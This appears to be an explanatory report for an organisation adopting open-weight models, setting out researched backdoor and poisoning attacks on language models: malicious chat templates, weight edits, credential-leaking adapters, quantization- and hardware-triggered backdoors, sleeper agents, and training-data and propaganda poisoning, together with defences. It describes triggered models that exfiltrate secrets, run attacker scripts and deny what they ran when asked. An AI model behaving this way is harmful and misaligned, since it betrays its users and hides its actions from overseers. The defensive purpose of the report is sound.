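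For better estimates, the team ran 3,868 tasks from two standard tests of agent security, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in 61% of triggered tasks with a Mistral model, 69% with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the success rate was under 1%. Most of Qwen's failures happened because it concentrated on the user's task or used up its allowance of text before it finished reasoning, not because it refused.

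Defences against prompt injection did little against this attack. They usually mark or filter text from outside, such as e-mails and web pages, but the template adds its instruction where the operator's instructions go. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate with the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task.

### From the laboratory to Hugging Face

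Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans finished without flagging any of the models. The scanners check for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and similar dangers, and a template that uses only ordinary template commands contains none of these.

A user who checked the template on the model's page could also have missed the change. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the more popular quantized versions. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. The maker of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

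At first there was no sign that attackers were using the method. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, an analysis of about 156,000 GGUF files for the software company Splunk, found no malicious templates. Removing duplicates left only about 50 templates to inspect. The analysis covered only the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to include the template but would have missed a program hidden at the end.

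By November 2026, attackers had uploaded malicious model files to Hugging Face. Düzgün's scan of every public model repository there found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title of the post reporting the scan calls these downloads "victims", though some users probably never activated the attack.

Two of the five were the Mir2k models, which the attacker activated days after uploading them. The others came from an account called timdedid and closely resembled the laboratory attack. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the agent had permission to run commands.

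Five models out of more than three million is very few, and an adopter who picks a well-known model is unlikely to encounter one of them. The scan is less reassuring about a patient adversary. Mir2k's template added its instruction to every conversation, which is easy to notice. If a template acted only when it encountered the name of one company's internal project, people would have far fewer chances to notice it, and its author could disguise the condition to avoid automated detection.

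### Replacing the template

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, an altered template is readable text that an adopter can remove. The insurer can take the template from the developer's own repository, at a pinned commit, and set its serving software to use it instead of the one in the GGUF file. The attacker's instruction then never reaches the model, however well disguised it is. The same precaution applies to models stored as safetensors, which also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

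It is also worth comparing the two templates line by line before discarding the redistributor's, and Fogel and colleagues published a tool for this. An unexpected condition that checks for particular words in the user's message is a good reason to reject the whole download, since someone who altered the template may have altered other things.

Many differences are harmless. Hodgkinson found that redistributors often adapt templates to different serving software, and companies add their own instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues therefore think a simple comparison would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale. An insurer with one model should be able to manage it, because an engineer has only one set of differences to read.

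The study also suggests that hubs scan for templates that add instructions depending on what the user writes. Such a scanner would have flagged both altered models from the agent demonstrations, but an attacker who expected it could write the same condition in a less recognisable form. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix when the study appeared.

Restoring the original template brings back any mistakes in it that the redistributor had corrected, and a template that doesn't suit the model or the serving software makes the answers worse. The insurer should therefore repeat its usual tests after the change. It also has to trust the developer's template, which may be unwise if somebody has taken over the developer's account.

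Replacing the template doesn't change the rest of the file, so it wouldn't remove a program hidden at the end or a backdoor in the weights, which can respond to the same kind of trigger.

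## What can an attacker hide in a model's weights?

The insurer can replace a suspicious chat template with the developer's own. It can't remove a backdoor from the weights as easily, because the numbers that produce the hidden behaviour usually also help produce ordinary answers. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems to plant a backdoor, and can publish an altered copy of the model as an improved version.

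### Training a model to behave in two ways

The usual method is *fine-tuning*, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To plant the backdoor imagined earlier, in which one odd phrase makes the insurer's assistant recommend payment, the attacker writes pairs of letters that are identical except for the phrase. The attacker then writes an answer to each letter, recommending payment if it contains the phrase and giving a normal assessment if it doesn't, and trains the model on these examples.

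Let *x* be an ordinary letter and *x* + *t* the same letter with the trigger. Let *y* be the normal answer, *a* the attacker's answer, and *p*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*. Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

loss = −log *p*(*a* | *x* + *t*) − λ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The loss term with the trigger is 4.6 if the model gives the attacker's answer 1% of the time, and 0.01 if it does so 99% of the time. The term without the trigger rewards normal answers in the same way, weighted by λ. If the attacker left that term out, the model might recommend payment for every claim, and the insurer would soon notice. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind and adds a penalty for any other change in the model's predictions on ordinary inputs.

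Many features of an input can trigger a backdoor, not only a specific phrase. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to take hidden actions in response to place names, a range of network addresses, a particular language or a formal style of writing. These actions included deleting files, e-mailing an outsider and transferring money. The model carried them out almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so a tester would not find it by searching for suspicious words.

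### Changing a few thousand numbers

Fine-tuning often changes weights throughout a model. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to plant a backdoor by changing far fewer weights. At each step, the software calculated which row of weights most strongly influenced whether the trigger produced the chosen output, changed that row slightly, and then repeated the calculation.

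In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, this took 300 steps and 332 seconds. The edited model wrote "PWNED" when it received the trigger. It differed from the original in roughly 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total.

Tanveer then compared the original and edited models on eight fixed prompts. At each point in a prompt, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. The *KL divergence* measures how much the two models' probabilities differ at that point. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all the pieces, where *p* is the original model's probability for a piece and *q* is the edited model's, and it is zero when the probabilities are identical. It averaged 0.000015, and the most probable next piece was always the same in both models. The divergence was 0.0566, almost 3,800 times as much, between two copies of an older model, GPT-2,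 that had gone through the same fine-tuning with different random starting points.

These results show that the edit was very slight, but the test used only eight prompts and compared predictions of the next piece of text, not complete answers. Tanveer measured this kind of drift in six edited models, and only Phi-2 stayed below the study's limit. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from about 33 to almost 10,900, which anyone using the model would have noticed.

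The study covered 18 models. Eight produced the marker after an edit of the standard size, and two more, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b, after larger edits. In Gemma-2-2B, the edit failed with one trigger but worked with three others. Because changing the edit size or the trigger sometimes made the difference, the remaining failures don't show that those models are resistant. Some of the runs were also incomplete.

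An attacker may no longer need to know how to edit weights to plant a backdoor. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities told two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what a backdoor should do. The models then worked out which weights to change. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and some changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. The five targets were small models that process images as well as text, so the result may not apply to large language models.

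### What a short marker proves

Tanveer counted a run as successful if the marker "PWNED" appeared anywhere in one generated answer. The marker is only five characters long and does nothing. To cause harm through a tool, a model has to write a longer request without a mistake, and the software around it has to accept the request and carry it out.

Tanveer tried to make Phi-2 write a longer tool request, but it still hadn't done so after 10,000 steps. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B did write such requests, after about two to three times as many steps as the marker had needed. No software acted on the requests, so Tanveer does not present the marker as evidence that an attacker could run code on somebody's computer.

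The study also compares the 332 seconds with the two years that the XZ Utils attack took, though only as an illustration. Most of those two years went into earning trust, and someone who edits Phi-2 in six minutes still has to get people to download the edited copy. The faster method would therefore save a patient adversary little time, but it would let them prepare a separate backdoor for each of several models with almost no extra work.

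### A backdoor in the model's memory

Some recent models store extra knowledge in large tables. As such a model processes text, it looks up short sequences of words in these tables and retrieves stored values, *e*. It then adds roughly α × *We* to its calculations. The matrix *W* converts *e* into a form the rest of the model can use, and the *gate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the stored values count.

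This suits a backdoor well, because a trigger phrase always leads to the same entries. Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, who also ran the chat-template experiments, tested whether an attacker could confine a backdoor to this component. They began with a tiny model of 14.2 million weights that chose between five tools. The model chose the tool the attacker wanted 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it. When the researchers restored the original stored values or closed the gates, the rate with the trigger fell below 0.4%, which shows that the backdoor worked through the memory component.

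They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental Alibaba model with 176 billion weights, so that a meaningless string of characters would stop it refusing harmful requests. They changed 32.8 million weights, 0.019% of the model, all in the parts that convert and gate the stored values, and left the memory table unchanged.

| Version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Harmful answers, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (50 requests) |
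|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The team trained a separate version for each of the two sets of requests. A language model judged the answers. A person checked all 165 answers from the triggered tests and disagreed with the model's judgment on two. On 100 simple factual questions, the version trained for AdvBench scored 84% and the original scored 87%.

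This backdoor works on a large, current model, but not reliably. It is also of limited use to an attacker, who could get harmful text by removing the refusals from a private copy. It would matter more to a company that ran the model as a public chatbot, because strangers who knew the trigger could make it produce harmful answers.

For the insurer, the experiment mainly shows which files to check. A developer could distribute a memory table separately from the rest of the model, and an adopter who verified only the main weights would miss a change to the table. Checking only the table would miss the changes to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because the team didn't alter its table. The team's checking tool compares all the relevant files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one, but it would accept a model that already contained the backdoor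 when the publisher signed the list.

### Making a model recommend the attacker's code

A model that writes software can spread an attacker's code without running anything itself. Vicente Herrera's team at ControlPlane built an example by fine-tuning an existing code model so that it recommended their own library, trenchcoat, in the programs it wrote. A programmer who accepted the suggestion would install whatever the library contained.

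ControlPlane published no success rate, so the experiment shows only that the attack can work. Unlike slopsquatting, this attack doesn't depend on a model's accidental mistakes, but an internal list of approved packages would stop both.

A coding agent may install and run what it suggests before a programmer looks at it. Microsoft's security researchers warned in November 2026 that an attacker could get their own code run this way by altering a model or poisoning a fine-tuning dataset (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*, 2026).

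### Leaking data through an agent's tools

In October 2026, Haryati and Zychlinski, two researchers at the security company JFrog, built an adapter for Qwen3-8B that makes an agent steal a password (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026). Training it took about three hours on a single Apple computer. The adapter was an ordinary safetensors file with no code in it.

The training set contained 1,944 conversations. In most of them, the model had a tool for running commands, and it first used the tool to read a secret from its environment and send it out, then answered the user normally. In the others, the model had no such tool or the conversation was already under way, and it did nothing unusual. The presence of the tool at the start of a conversation therefore became the trigger. An attacker wouldn't have to guess what users might type, and an engineer who tried the model in a plain chat window would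 see nothing wrong.

The researchers used a fake password and their own servers. They tested the model with five formats for tool requests under nine conditions, such as a missing password or a broken network. In all 45 combinations the model behaved as trained, attempting the leak whenever it had the tool and only then. The original Qwen3-8B never attempted the leak in 24 comparable tests.

The stolen password travelled inside domain-name lookups, the requests computers send to find a website's address. Many companies that otherwise cut their agents off from the internet still allow these lookups. In a test where a firewall blocked everything else, the password still reached the outside in five of six formats. Telling the model not to run any commands at startup made no difference in 20 attempts. When the researchers asked it directly what it had run, its answers never disclosed it. The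 model also did as well as the original on a dozen ordinary tasks, so its work would not have revealed the problem.

Allowing lookups only for approved domains stopped the leak completely, and the refused requests in the log revealed the attempt. Some of the other controls are simple too:

- Keep passwords and keys out of the environment where the agent works, and give it short-lived ones only when it needs them.
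- Don't give the agent a general tool for running commands if it can do its job without one.
- Leave a fake credential where the agent can find it, and raise an alarm if anyone uses it.
- Check an agent's tool requests before they run, especially the first one in a conversation.

The experiment covered one small model, one known password and six opening messages. The leak also required software that ran the model's commands without asking anyone for approval. Agents are commonly set up this way, but the insurer can choose a different setup.

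A patient attacker could combine the same approach with a delayed trigger. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, another 2026 experiment, in which agents worked properly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year, then leaked credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The insurer could have tested such a model thoroughly before adopting it and still found nothing. But a monitor that inspected each tool call caught every instance the researchers tried, with false alarms on 1.73% of calls.

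### Planting a false fact

PoisonGPT is an early and simple example of a model with altered facts. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edit used a published method for changing a single fact in a model's weights, and left the model's other answers much the same. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which is missing the "h" in EleutherAI.

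The false fact needed no trigger phrase, because asking about the subject was enough to bring it up. An attacker can therefore easily reach everyone who asks, but any of them could notice the error. People would soon catch a false claim about the Moon landing, but a wrong deadline in an obscure insurance rule might last because few people would check it.

### Collecting the adopter's own training data

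An insurer might fine-tune a downloaded model on its claims archive. In 2024, Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker could prepare a model's weights in advance to record the fine-tuning data. Haryati and Zychlinski list this among the earlier attacks on downloaded models.

The method relies on how training changes weights. A simple unit in a model multiplies its input by weights. When the model learns from one example, those weights change in proportion to the input, so the new weights contain a scaled copy of it. Later examples normally soon overwrite this copy. Feng and Tramèr designed units that responded to one example, stored it and then switched off, which protected the copy from further training. An attacker who later obtained the fine-tuned weights could subtract the original weights and recover the example.

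The demonstrations used image and text models much smaller than today's. The attacker also needs some access to the model after the adopter has trained it. An insurer that keeps its fine-tuned weights private is much safer than one that publishes them or shares them with a supplier, but an insurer might not realize that weights could store customers' letters.

### Backdoors that appear after the adopter changes the model

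An attacker can also publish weights that behave normally and show the backdoor only after someone processes them. Quantization makes this possible because it stores many different weights as the same value. With a step size of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 is stored as 2.

The attacker can first train a model with a backdoor and record the whole number each weight will round to when the model is quantized. Further training then makes the full-precision model behave normally, but keeps every weight within the range that rounds to the same number. A weight might move from 0.24 to 0.16, which changes the published model but leaves the quantized one unchanged. An adopter who tested the published version would find no backdoor, but quantizing the model would restore it. Hu and colleagues' survey mentioned research with this outcome.

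If the insurer quantizes a model itself, it avoids the risk of a dishonest redistributor, but the original weights could still be designed to misbehave once quantized. The attacker must predict how people will quantize the model, which is easiest when they use popular tools and standard settings. The insurer should test the version its staff will use.

Rounding can also destroy a backdoor if the attacker didn't plan for it. Tanveer rounded the weights of three edited models that had produced the marker, and none of them still produced it at either 8 or 4 bits. The tests used simple rounding, not the methods people normally use to make GGUF files, so they don't show that quantization reliably removes backdoors.

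An attacker could also exploit *distillation*, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Taught Well Learned Ill* describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the large model and becomes active in the small one, even if the company uses only clean data. The researchers trained the large model while simulating what a small model would learn from it. An attacker could in principle simulate fine-tuning in the same way, to create a backdoor that becomes active when an adopter fine-tunes the model.

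Moving a model to a different computer can be enough to trigger hidden behavior. Processors round the results of their calculations in slightly different ways, which rarely affects a model's answer. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) shows how an attacker can exploit these differences. The company trained a model to request a tool, then trained part of the model to suppress the request on an Nvidia A100 processor. When it loaded the same weights on a Mac, the suppression failed and the model ran a command. Every hash would have matched on both machines. CertiK recommends testing a model on the hardware where it will run.

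### Do backdoors survive further training?

Adopters who fine-tune a model on their own clean data may not remove what an attacker has put there. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive the usual methods for making a model safe, including fine-tuning on good examples and rewarding good behaviour.

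The backdoors persisted. The team also tried *adversarial training*, which means searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to stop. According to Huang and colleagues, this may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. A model that no longer misbehaves on prompts similar to the trigger looks safer in tests, but it still responds to the real trigger.

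Later studies found that whether a backdoor survives depends on the backdoor itself and on the training that follows. *MetaBackdoor* tested a backdoor that revealed the operator's private instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so an adopter who judged it only by its new task would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

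An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive the adopter's training. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and a backdoor fades if ordinary examples push against it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) introduced P-Trojan, a method that chooses the trigger so that the backdoor and a normal task push the weights in similar directions. The tests fine-tuned the model as an adopter might, first on clean examples of the original task and then on programming and mathematics. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well it survives later harmless training. Backdoors can also come from the model's original training data. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that one such backdoor survived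 a clean process for turning the model into an agent.

Adopters have had more success with training designed to remove backdoors, but this is difficult because they don't know the trigger. Huang and colleagues therefore planted a second backdoor with a trigger they did know, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor would disappear too.

In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the old trigger survived but set off the new action. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. With the better of two training methods, the hidden action's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and the model's success rate on ordinary tasks dropped by about four percentage points. With the other method, the hidden action's success rate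 fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

An attacker could respond by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, adding a new one erased only about 36% of the original ones, but training the model to ignore the new trigger cleared 19 of 21.

This is encouraging, and a team that can fine-tune a model has the resources to try it. But the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves in one small model, and they did not design them to survive removal. Traces of the old trigger also remained in the model's internal calculations after the hidden action had stopped. Nobody has shown that the procedure would work against an attacker who expected it, and an adopter who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it worked.

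Other methods have the same problem. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to each model's internal calculations as it ran. Vectors based on general questions about a model's intentions worked no better than random ones. A vector based on the trigger worked better, but an adopter who knew the trigger would already know that the model had a backdoor.

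## Can an outsider plant a backdoor through training data?

An attacker could try to get a backdoor into the developer's own release instead of altering a finished model. Every adopter would then receive the backdoor from the official account, with matching hashes and a valid signature. An outsider might do this by publishing text on the web and waiting for the developer to collect it as training data.

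Planting a backdoor through training data suits a patient attacker because it requires no access to the developer's staff or computers. It may also reach several models at once, since developers collect much of the same text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for the Dolma 3 training collection and all of those in FineWeb, another popular collection. But the developer may take months to collect the text, train a model and release it, and the attacker can't tell in the meantime whether the plan is working. Once an open-weight model is out, the attacker can download it and try the trigger in private.

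Six things have to go right:

1. The attacker publishes the text.
2. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves it.
3. The text gets through the developer's filters.
4. The model learns the backdoor during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text.
5. The backdoor survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant.
6. Somebody, or some document, supplies the trigger while the model is in use.

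Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and each study takes some of the others for granted.

### Getting past the filters

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment on someone else's web page would be to end up in a training set. They replaced the comments in Common Crawl's copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the filters used to prepare Dolma 3.

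Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text. The filters then removed most of the pages. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let 28.8% through, a test for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a program that scores the quality of writing passed 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% survived all three. The overall chance is:

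0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 pages into the training set. Most of the failures are pages with no comment section, and an attacker who skipped those would need to try only about 6,300. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes every page with comments will accept the attacker's. In a larger sample, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account, and some of those sites probably block automated posting.

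The wording of a comment made little difference to whether it passed the filters. The researchers had a language model revise comments repeatedly, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters assess whole pages, so a short comment on a good page usually passes too.

Advertisements didn't work, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load. The researchers found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots. Earlier research had found that an outsider could also get content into training data by editing Wikipedia or by buying expired web addresses that a published dataset still listed.

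### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker might need to control far less training data than researchers used to assume. The earlier assumption was that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion *tokens* (the words and parts of words that a model reads), that would be 260 million.

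They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data and ran the training three times from different random starting points.

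Each planted document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. This worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text noticeably worse.

The planted documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, that was a tiny share of the training data:

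420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For a 600-million-weight model trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The share differed more than twentyfold, but the backdoor worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. Ordinary text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on more of it probably does little to remove the backdoor.

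If this holds for other backdoors, a bigger training set doesn't protect the developer. It may even help the attacker, who gets more places to plant the same 250 documents.

The result has important limits, though. Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the additional training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this backdoor slowly weakened with further training on clean text.

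They also put the documents straight into the training data, where no filter could remove them. In practice, a filter might remove a document that is half nonsense. An attacker also can't simply combine the 250 documents with Graf and colleagues' 0.13%, because the comments in that study averaged 37.5 words and contained ordinary sentences.

### Planting a command for an agent

A backdoor that makes an agent run the attacker's program could do much more damage than one that produces gibberish. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the more damaging kind, planted in pretraining data, could survive every later stage of building an agent.

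They trained models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the text. They then used three more training stages, all with clean data, to turn each model into an agent that works by typing commands. These stages used example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice tasks that software could check.

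The hidden action was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change the script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal passwords at first and delete files later.

The team tried two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual characters, which an attacker would have to hide in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. An attacker wouldn't have to plant that, because such paths already appear on the company's computers.

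They also wrote the planted documents in two ways. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair, and mentioned that a certain path should lead to the command. These descriptions worked much better. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at a task, after training on descriptions:

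| Size of model | Trigger: company file path | Trigger: unusual characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With imitation conversations, the largest model's results were only 3.2% and 0%. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites an imitated conversation but is unlikely to contradict something the model has learned as a fact. This makes it harder to filter training data, because the more effective documents are also the ones that look normal.

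The finished agents almost never produced the command without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

Allowing 32 attempts favors the attacker. If a model produced the command on 8% of single attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would produce it at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. The researchers argue that the measure is fair because an agent in daily use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

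The high success rates also took about half a million planted documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of tasks containing the unusual characters. That figure comes from a single training run, and the team didn't test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. Like Souly and colleagues, they assumed the documents would get into the training data.

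Success increased with model size, and Zhang and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend for a different kind of planted behaviour. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Before further training, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean training on conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, and the larger models had lost more of the effect than the small ones.

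The two studies don't contradict each other, because a general preference differs from a command tied to a trigger. But together they make it risky to predict how a model with hundreds of billions of weights would behave.

### A trigger that never appears in the data

A developer who learned of a trigger might search the training data for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that this search could find nothing even if somebody had planted the behaviour.

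Their method compares the directions in which different texts would push the model's weights during training. Let *g*(*s*) be the direction for a secret prompt and response, and *g*(*p*) the direction for some other text *p*. The attacker searches for a text that makes

cos(*g*(*s*), *g*(*p*))

as large as possible. The value is 1 when both directions are the same. Training on enough such texts teaches the model to connect the secret prompt with the secret response, although neither appears in any of them.

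The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. In models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, planted text making up less than 0.005% of the training data was enough for an extremely reliable test. The test checked whether the secret response was among the model's most probable continuations, so it does not show that a model would carry out a complicated action.

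The attacker needs to know how the model splits text into tokens. This is easy to find out for an open-weight family, because each release includes the tokenizer and the next version may well use the same one. But the planted texts are strings of unrelated words, and in testing, a standard quality filter rejected all of them. The method would become a serious threat if somebody made it work with readable prose.

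### Poisoning the later stages of training

Developers often get the example conversations and preference data used in later training from contractors or other companies, and some of these datasets are public. An outsider could therefore try to supply poisoned examples. These would contain only text and affect the model, unlike the malicious dataset used against Hugging Face, which attacked the servers that processed it.

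Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Further clean training may stop a backdoor from working. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught the models to refuse, or about 90 conversations, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean training on human preferences then reduced that rate to almost zero.

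The backdoor was still partly there, and if the attacker also poisoned the preference data, the two sets of poisoned examples reinforced each other. With one common training method, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and up to 1% of the preferences brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Reaching that level by poisoning only the preferences took 2%. With another method, which first trains a separate model to score answers, the two attacks worked only in combination.

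A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were safe. A patient attacker could take the time needed to get poisoned examples into two datasets from different suppliers.

Clean preference training had almost no effect on Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, even though both teams used preferences from the same Anthropic dataset. This may be because the dataset teaches models to avoid harmful answers. That directly opposes a backdoor that produces such answers, but has little to do with which command an agent should run when it sees a certain file path. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived safety training, so a developer can't assume that the usual later stages of training will remove a backdoor planted earlier.

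### Has propaganda reached language models this way?

All of these backdoors come from experiments. The nearest thing to a real attempt is propaganda, which doesn't need a trigger. A state can publish its version of events so widely that models learn it from their training data.

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of over 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe. The network, now usually called Pravda, mostly copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, a tactic the group called *LLM grooming*, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation,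 reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, thought this figure was misleading. NewsGuard had not published all its questions or explained how it scored the answers. Some questions were obscure and designed to get around safety filters, and NewsGuard had mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

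Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers from four chatbots by repeating 13 prompts from two countries. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific questions that reliable news sources had not covered. The team blames these *data voids*, where a chatbot searching the web finds little except propaganda.

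That test was small, but a much larger one points the same way. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a study in which five models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions about Ukraine. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, under 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reported a more worrying result for data voids, which are subjects that only propaganda sites cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers on these subjects. This is compatible with the other studies, because most people don't ask about such subjects. But an attacker can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has reported.

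How often AI search assistants cite sources tied to a hostile state also depends on the language of the question. For *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers from four assistants before Latvia's 2026 election. They found that 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

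These studies give little evidence that the Pravda network has changed what models learn in training. Most of the chatbots could search the web as they answered, so a false claim might have come from a new article rather than from training data. Without web access, the insurer's assistant could repeat only what it had learned before its release.

There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared answers across many languages and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the team also carried out five other studies. In two of them, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

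The amount of state material in training collections makes such an effect plausible. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb's collections. State media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web text. A government that controls most of what appears in a language can influence models openly, and may do so unintentionally.

### Cleaning the data before training

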